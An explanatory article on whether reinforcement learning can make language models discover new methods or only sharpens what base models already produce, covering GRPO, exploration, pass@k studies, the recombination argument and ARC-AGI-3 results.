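# Whether training data limits what reinforcement-learned language models can discover

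## How language models are trained and what exploration means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of one) that could come next. Developers first train it on a fixed body of text, mostly written by people. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In board games and video games, reinforcement learning has produced strategies that nobody had taught the program. Researchers disagree about whether it can do the same for language models. Training can only reward outputs that the model produces, and these depend, at least at the start, on the text it learned from. A solution so rare that the model never produces it can't be rewarded. This might make some discoveries impossible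 for such a model, or it might only mean that they take a great deal of computation.

### From a body of text to a base model

Next-token training works through the text one position at a time. At each position the model computes probabilities from the tokens so far, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to maximise as the sum over all positions t of

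log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the training text contains "the square root of 144 is 12" and the model gives "12" a probability of 0.2, which has a natural logarithm of about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the logarithm rises to about −0.11. The objective measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether a statement is true or a proof works. To write, the model samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Because it has learned a probability for each next token in each context, it can produce sequences that no document contains.

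Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on different text. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer written by a person or another model, and only the answer's tokens count towards the sum.

Few developers publish all their training data, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The second used 100 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the team deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces" (step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer). The next stages were a short one on long documents, fine-tuning on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that everything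 after the base stages used about 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the first stage.

The term "base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and that model may already have learned from a good deal of machine-written reasoning.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most relevant variety here. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods scored outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function. The verifier can be an answer key, a set of unit tests for code, or a proof checker. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and a rollout is one complete output sampled from it.

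In each training step, the system draws a batch of questions and samples several rollouts for each. The verifier marks every rollout 1 or 0. An update then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful rollouts more probable and those of failed rollouts less probable. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tried.

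In symbols, the goal is to maximise the expected reward

J(θ) = E over questions x [ E over outputs y from the policy [ r(x, y) ] ],

where θ stands for the weights and r is the verifier's mark. This is just the model's average success rate. The inner average runs over every output the policy could produce, but no one can compute it that way, so training estimates it from a handful of samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that methods of this family learn only from what the current model generates. An excellent solution with a probability of one in a billion is part of the formula and, almost always, absent from the estimate.

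How large should the push on each rollout be? *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the answer that many systems now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and every token of the rollout receives that same number. Take a group of eight rollouts with two successes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight numbers sum to zero. With only one success in the group, that rollout would get +2.65, and with seven successes each would get +0.38, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing in that step.

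Dividing by the standard deviation has its critics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions where the rollouts hardly differ in correctness. It also notes that dropping the division gives less weight to questions with many failures and a few successes, which are arguably the ones a model has most to learn from.

GRPO also clips each update and can penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, so the policy moves in small steps. Over thousands of steps it can still move a long way, and its rollouts change with it. *DeepSeekMath* illustrates this with a small comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One version trained on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and another on correct answers sampled afresh from the current model. They did about equally well early on, but the version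 with fresh samples later did clearly better. So although the base model generates the first rollouts, its influence on later ones is less direct.

### Exploration in classical reinforcement learning

Exploration means trying outputs that the current policy does not favour, to learn whether they earn more reward. The standard simple example is a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A player who tries each machine once and then stays with whichever has paid best so far may keep playing a mediocre one forever, because the best machine happened to pay little on its only pull.

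The simplest way to make a program explore is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, as *ExTra* (2019) defines it, the program picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently rates highest. Softmax, or Boltzmann, exploration also picks actions at random but gives better-rated ones a higher probability. *ExTra* classifies both methods as undirected because their exploration is almost entirely random.

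Directed methods keep a record of where the program has been. A count-based method adds a bonus such as β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of times the program has tried an action in a given state and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β after one try and a tenth of β after a hundred. This rewards the program for returning to rarely tried actions, even if they have produced no other reward yet. Counts become less useful in large problems because, as *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) notes, the program visits most states at most once. One remedy, from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), is the pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar a state is based on its similarity to earlier ones.

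An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective, which slows the policy's drift towards always choosing the same option. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Two options at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. *Count Counts* (2025) derives the bonus as a generalised ε-greedy rule, in which better alternatives get more of the random trials. This exploration is still undirected, because the bonus holds no information about what the program has already tried.

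### What takes its place in a language model

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Yang and colleagues point out that the next state is therefore just the old one with a token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A program playing a video game may enter a room it could not have predicted, whereas a language model working on a mathematics problem without tools receives no new outside information until the verifier scores its answer.

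The basic source of variety in a language model's outputs is random sampling of tokens, though researchers have also tried novelty bonuses and tree search. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. The model computes a score z for each token and samples tokens with probability proportional to exp(z/τ). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets 98% of their combined probability at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1, and 73% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

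Temperature can be raised only so far. DeepSeek-AI sampled at temperature 1 in the first round of training R1 and lowered it to 0.7 in the second, because higher values produced incoherent text. Temperature affects every token, including those in the middle of a calculation, where only one continuation is right. Training itself also tends to reduce the variety of the model's output. *Let it Calm* (2025) describes this "entropy collapse" as an early narrowing of what the model generates.

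Rollouts can differ in wording without differing in approach. When a model is asked to sum the first hundred odd numbers, one rollout might pair 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, getting fifty pairs of 200, or 10,000. Another might open with "Let us" instead of "First" and use other letters, but do the same pairing. A different approach would arrange the odd numbers as L-shaped layers that build up a 100-by-100 square. A higher temperature makes the choice of every token more random, but only occasionally does that choice determine which of the two methods the rollout follows.

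Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that, for programs that act through text, two differently worded outputs may amount to the same action, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word and have different results. They also had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose among slot machines for 500 pulls. At temperature 0.7 it chose the best machine 10% of the time, and in 90% of runs it never chose that machine in the second half of the pulls. At temperature 1.5 it chose the best machine 68% of the time, compared with 82% for a classical algorithm that favours rarely tried options. Raising the temperature can therefore help a lot, but this is about the most favourable case for it, because naming a machine takes so few words that a different token usually means a different action.

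The link is looser for long outputs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how widely conversations between models ranged in meaning. The range was widest at middle temperatures and narrower at both zero and the highest setting. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that some models had higher token-level uncertainty after RLVR but produced a narrower range of final answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that most current exploration methods for language models vary tokens or local decisions and leave the overall strategy to chance.

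In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) give the clearest measurement of what ordinary sampling misses. They looked at the first token of answers to school mathematics problems, usually a filler such as "First" or "To". The model gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.65 and its twentieth most likely about 0.000013. When they forced the model to start with the twentieth token and then continue as usual, it answered correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the most likely token, and the rest of the answer also differed in meaning. Even at temperature 2, a group of eight rollouts would include the twentieth token as an opening only about 1.4% of the time.

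Spreading the rollouts evenly over several openers during GRPO training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy on four harder test sets from 37.6% to 43.8%. Two of those sets have only 30 problems, so solving one more problem changes the score by more than three points. Openers that differ in meaning may also lead to the same solution method. Still, the model could already produce competent alternatives that standard sampling almost never drew.

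### Support, practical reach and pass@k

The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. The exponential in the temperature formula is never exactly zero, so, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model's support includes every finite text that the generation rules permit. That includes a correct proof of any provable theorem, if the proof fits in the allowed length, along with every garbled version of it. Sampling settings can shrink the support. Yue and colleagues, for instance, tested models with "top-p" sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

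A model can give a correct solution positive probability and still almost never produce it. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token solution would come up on average once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

The more useful notion is practical reach, which is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues call this empirical support, and in their experiments they drew up to 16,384 samples per question. Whether a problem is within reach depends on the total probability of all its correct outputs, so a model can reach a problem even if each correct output is improbable.

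If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| p = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt can be nearly certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but it will probably still fail if its chance per attempt is a hundred times lower. As a rule of thumb, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one success becomes likely once the number of attempts, k, reaches about 1/p. For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, over the problems. They disagree about what a high pass@k at large k shows about a model's ability.

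Much of the argument about discovery conflates three questions. The first is what a model can output at all, which is nearly anything if sampling is unrestricted. The second is what it outputs within a realistic budget, which depends on p, the probability that a sample is correct, and on how many samples the budget allows. The third is what training can make reliable, whether by raising p from 0.01 to 0.9 or from one in a billion to a level where a verifier ever receives a correct answer. This depends only partly on p for the problem itself. R1-Zero's whole run made 1.6 passes over its questions, or about 26 rollouts for each, so a problem that stayed at p = 0.01 throughout would have had roughly a 23% chance of producing even one success to learn from. If training makes the model reliable on problems like that, much of the improvement probably comes from successes on other problems, which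 change the same weights.

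## The claim that a model can only recombine its training data

An old and simple argument against discovery by machines ignores probabilities and sampling budgets altogether. It holds that a language model can only rearrange what was in its training text, so nothing it writes is really new. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Training fits the model to a fixed body of text.
2. Whatever the model writes follows patterns in that text.
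3. A combination of known patterns is not a discovery.
4. Rewarding the model for its own outputs adds no new patterns.

The argument's conclusion is that a language model can't discover anything, even with reinforcement learning. Few critics assert all four premises, and they differ in which ones they assert.

### From the Analytical Engine to the stochastic parrot

Ada Lovelace made an early version of this claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

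One of Turing's replies was that machines often surprised him. This is a weak argument by itself, since dice surprise people too, but his explanation of the surprise is stronger. He said people wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Euclid's axioms fit on a page, and mathematicians spent two thousand years working out what follows from them. Turing also asked how anyone could be sure that their original work didn't just grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known principles. Anyone who denies that machines can be original because they learned from others has to explain why people, who also learned from others, are different.

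Later in the paper he compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile from outside sets off a disturbance, which dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above. He thought most minds are below the critical size and give back less than one idea for each idea they receive. He asked whether anyone could build a machine above it.

Lovelace's engine followed instructions that a person had written. Nobody writes the rules inside a language model, so the modern version of her objection replaces the programmer's instructions with the training text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known wording. It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper's main concerns were bias,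 environmental cost and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. It was not about discovery or models trained with a verifier.

### What critics claim now

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, objects mainly to how these models learn and search. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet. In his view, training always misses a long tail of questions, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a basic one. He also says a pure language model doesn't search for its answers. He considers sampling many outputs and keeping the best a very primitive form of search, and thinks a better one would work on abstract representations instead of words. He wants systems with a world model, which predicts the state that follows from a given state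 and action.

LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that more synthetic data and new tweaks to reinforcement learning would never take language models to superintelligence. At a 2026 conference, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called the models essentially useless for "real signals" such as video and industrial sensor data. These criticisms are about the data and the method, and they don't imply that a combination of known ideas can't be a discovery.

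François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well machines handle new problems, distinguishes base models from reasoning models. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation write that base models are limited to memorization and "interpolative retrieval" of patterns in their training data. But they credit models that reason at length before answering with some "fluid intelligence", an ability to cope with problems unlike those seen before. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had already said that an early reasoning model required people to revise all their intuitions about AI. Chollet's team thinks, however, that the new ability works only in fields where the base model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a fundamental constraint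 that human reasoning doesn't share. The team accepts that models can produce new results in such fields, and cites one in quantum physics, but denies that they can produce innovations that change a field's paradigm.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the narrowest claim. He grants that language models are good at induction (finding regularities in data) and increasingly at deduction (working out what follows from premises), but denies that they can do abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something surprising). His example is general relativity. When Einstein began, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and the only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost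 no errors to reduce. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but couldn't come up with them itself.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Zahavy himself says that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's forces acting at a distance and the newer physics of fields, and that an AI system could plausibly flag such a conflict. So there was a signal, though it came from theory rather than measurements. The mathematics of curved space also already existed, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with it. Einstein still had to choose a few physical principles, above all that acceleration is indistinguishable from gravity, and that may well be beyond current models. But very few scientists have done anything comparable, and a machine that could do everything else could still discover a great deal.

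Judgements in this area also become outdated quickly. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) reported that, in January 2026, OpenAI's head of science thought the models were useful mostly for bringing together existing knowledge, including analogies between unrelated disciplines. In May, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026) that an OpenAI model's result on the unit distance problem, an open question since 1946, was "clearly impressive".

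### Two meanings of "recombine"

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) lists three forms of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Her earlier article *Creativity and artificial intelligence* gives poetic images and analogies as examples. Exploratory creativity finds things nobody had noticed within an established way of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. A chess player who finds a strong new opening move is exploring, because the rules stay the same.

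Transformational creativity changes the space itself. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes it as thinking something that one's existing style of thought had made impossible. The standard example is the discovery of benzene's structure. Chemists pictured carbon compounds as open chains, but no open chain explained benzene's behaviour well. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the chain could close into a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry. Boden holds that AI can model all three forms of creativity.

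In a weak sense, to recombine is to build something out of parts that already exist. Kekulé did this, since carbon atoms, bonds and rings were all familiar, and so does nearly everyone who discovers anything. A model does recombine its training data in this sense, but the result can still be a discovery.

In the strong sense of "recombine," a model produces only close variations on combinations already in its data, or at least never changes the space it works in. If models are limited in this way, it's more plausible that their outputs aren't discoveries, although a model can still discover a lot by exploring a space without changing it. But the claim that they are limited in this way needs more evidence than the fact that they learned from text. The argument seems compelling mainly because it switches from the weak sense of "recombine" to the strong one partway through.

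A recent case shows how much the claim depends on what "recombine" means. Scientific American describes an OpenAI paper on groups, the algebraic structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and the paper establishes that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. After studying the argument as he would a human's, he and some colleagues found it less novel because it pasted together ideas from the existing literature. In Boden's terms, they are calling the method combinational. Still, the answer was unknown until those ideas were combined.

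### Whether the training text is all the model has

The premise that a model draws only on a fixed body of text is accurate for a base model when its training ends. In use, though, a model also draws on its prompt, which can include a paper published yesterday, a program's output or an experiment's result. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a LessWrong post, argues that users can teach a model a new trick without retraining it, but only if they supply enough information to specify the trick precisely.

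The premise about patterns depends on what counts as a pattern. There are about 8 × 10²³ ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any training set, so no model can have seen more than a tiny fraction of the possible sums. A model that has learned the rule for carrying digits follows a pattern in its data and still writes sums that nobody has written before, while a model that has memorized common sums also follows patterns but gets new sums wrong. Zahavy cites research in which transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, struggled to infer even basic rules of arithmetic. He also cites evidence that large models sometimes learn shortcuts that fit the data without capturing its underlying structure. Researchers have to test each skill separately to find out whether a model has learned a rule or a shortcut.

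Experimenters can test more cleanly whether a model combines skills if they build the training data themselves, because then they know which combinations it contains. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes a test in which each task applied five functions in a row to a string of symbols. In the main experiment the functions were bijections, rules that replace each symbol with another and never send two symbols to the same one. The model wrote out the string after every step. After training on only 30 to 100 sequences of functions, the transformer handled 3,125 unseen sequences almost perfectly. An LSTM, an older type of network, failed in the same set-up, so the result depends on the architecture as well as the data.

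That is strong evidence that a transformer can perform combinations it hasn't already seen. But this kind of combining is very easy, because the prompt specifies which functions to apply and in what order, and writing out every intermediate string turns an unfamiliar five-step task into five familiar one-step tasks. A mathematician looking for a proof has to choose the steps, and being able to carry out any given sequence is little help in picking the right one. With 1,000 known techniques, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences for a five-step proof.

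Other experiments had less encouraging results. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) cites earlier findings that transformers generalized poorly to unseen combinations of familiar parts. By contrast, a person who knows "walk" and "twice" and learns a made-up verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) found that feeding one function's output into another is significantly harder for transformers than averaging or multiplying functions, because the inner function changes the inputs that the outer one receives. So transformers can combine skills in new ways, but how well varies with the task, the training data and whether they write out the steps. These findings don't settle whether reinforcement learning improves this ability.

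### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the most demanding public attempt to test models on situations their training text doesn't cover. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten finished.

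To score a level, divide the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, then square the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first level of a five-level game gets at most 6.7% for that game. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private test games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In most games, therefore, the model was failing to complete even the first level efficiently.

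By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's tools for preserving the model's reasoning. With those tools and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

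Comparisons over time shouldn't mix the two Astra scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long histories tripled Sol's score, so part of the early failure may have been forgetting rather than an inability to cope with anything new. Astra is also still more expensive than a human player. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while a human player cost about $13.

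According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it had made up. In a separate test where it could run code, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra thus built a world model in LeCun's sense, which is a model that predicts the next state from an action, although it used text and code and he wants abstract representations. Playing this way also fits Zahavy's definition of abduction, since the player has to invent a rule that explains a surprising result. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction now seems too strong, unless it covers only hypotheses on the scale of new physical axioms.

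How strongly this counts against the recombination argument depends partly on Astra's training data. Chollet's team describes how a developer could get around a puzzle test by having a model generate similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, training on the successful reasoning and repeating the process, up to millions of puzzles. The team believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of ARC. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the correct code for the puzzles' colours, such as 3 for green, when the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games differ from the 25 public ones. That makes imitating the public games less useful, but OpenAI could still have trained Astra on a wide range of invented games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't settle whether it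 did.

If OpenAI did train Astra on similar games, the score would be much weaker evidence that it can cope with novelty, and LeCun could say that the developers had once again trained for the situation. But Astra would have learned the skill from machine-made games and a program that checks solutions, so a fixed body of human text would no longer be its only source. If OpenAI didn't, Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games with little to retrieve from its training data. Each case casts doubt on a different premise of the argument.

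The games still fall well short of testing discovery. ARC Prize itself notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. Someone designed every rule, so a player who works one out learns only what the designer already knew. Players also get confirmation of success after each level, whereas a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was good.

### Whether reward can add anything

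The premise that reward adds no new patterns is false if it means that reward adds no information. Suppose a model writes two proofs that look equally plausible given everything in its training text, and a proof checker accepts only one. That verdict was not in the text, and training on it changes the model. The amount of information added is small, however. R1-Zero's training run scored about 5.3 million rollouts, and a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the marks carried less than 0.7 megabytes in total. A base model is trained on trillions of tokens.

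Verifiers also differ in where their information comes from. An answer key contains only what its writers already knew. But a proof checker can check a proposed proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, and timing a program can show that it is faster than every earlier one. In such cases the reward can give the model information that no person had.

The premise is harder to dismiss if "patterns" means methods for solving problems, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces in its rollouts. If the base model already had every successful method, training only changed how often the model uses each one. Researchers test this by comparing models on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning.

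## The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

Many researchers think that current reinforcement learning teaches a language model no new methods. In their view, the base model already writes correct solutions to the problems that its trained version can solve, but mixes them with many wrong ones. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely, which they call sharpening. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes this as the view that the reasoning that solves hard problems already exists in the base model, and that reinforcement learning mainly reshapes the probabilities.

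Yue and colleagues give a reason to expect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only sharpens the base model. Programs have learned Go and Atari games by starting with random moves, but random text almost never earns a reward, so RLVR has to start from a model that already writes sensible text. Outputs unlike what that model usually writes are mostly nonsense, so the verifier rejects them and training makes them even rarer.

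Repeated sampling can test the account. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 5% of attempts and a hard one on 1%. Training raises the easy problem to 90% but, as a side effect, lowers the hard one to 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts averages 96% for the base model and only 51% for the trained model, so the base model overtakes the trained one somewhere between 1 and 256 attempts. If training had instead taught the model to solve many new problems, the trained model should keep its lead.

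Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison requires the model from before reinforcement learning, and developers of the largest commercial models rarely release it.

### Base models overtake when they get enough attempts

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of this claim. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME competition. Every model got the same prompt without worked examples, sampled at temperature 0.6, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem on most benchmarks.

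On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models solved more when k was large. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. A trained model that started nearly 30% higher than its base model on AIME also fell behind as k increased. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

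The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

A base model given hundreds of attempts at a math problem might reach the right number by luck, since the verifier checks only the final answer. To test this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school problems, the base model had 25 such cases and gave at least one sound argument in 24, while the trained model did so in 23 of 25. For AIME, the team first removed 12 problems that looked guessable. The base model then had sound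 reasoning in five of six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on the school problems, but six AIME cases are too few to rule it out on hard ones. The programming results are useful additional evidence because a program is much less likely to pass its unit tests by luck.

The team also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

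perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum over the T tokens of log P(token | everything before it) ).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the tokens had a geometric average probability of one half. The trained model's solutions had a low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the base model's own more predictable outputs. Yue and colleagues conclude that these reasoning paths were already in the base model.

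The perplexity test is the weakest part of the case that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model. It covered two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it may barely reflect a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. For example, if the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain.

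### How the narrowing develops during training

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 others for testing. They tried six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a second network. Single-attempt accuracy on the held-back problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. All six results were still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, and the team takes this as a sign that no current algorithm comes close to using the base model's full ability.

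But the six algorithms did not clearly narrow what the model could solve. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% of the held-back problems and the trained models between 67.0% and 69.7%. The narrowing appeared when the team continued the GRPO run:

| GRPO training step | Training problems, k = 1 | Held-back problems, k = 1 | Held-back problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
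| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while single-attempt accuracy on the held-out problems hardly changed, which looks like overfitting. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems, whereas R1-Zero's whole run made 1.6 passes over its questions. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from repeating a small problem set, and training on a larger set might preserve more coverage.

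Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's also helped but did not close the gap, which suggests that lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training or richer interaction with an environment would change it.

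### Counting gains and losses

An average score can stay the same after training even if the model solves some new questions and no longer solves others. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted every question into one of four groups: kept (both the base model and the trained model solve it at least once), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the base model does) and never solved. For mathematics, they usually drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, far more than Yue and colleagues did.

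Their main case was ProRL, which NVIDIA researchers produced with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. Four of Wu's co-authors had helped to build it, so they had no obvious motive to belittle it. In every comparison of a whole model, losses outnumbered gains. These are some of them:

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
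| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL's ratio of losses to gains, 175 to 48, makes training look worse than it was, because the base model had already solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. The missed questions were also the hardest, and some may have had faulty answer keys. Gains of this size contradict the claim that training never brings new problems within practical reach, although the base model still solved more questions in total.

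Individual tasks show all three patterns. In graph colouring, where a solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, the ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly on one attempt and the base model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. This is pure sharpening, and it is very useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first attempt.

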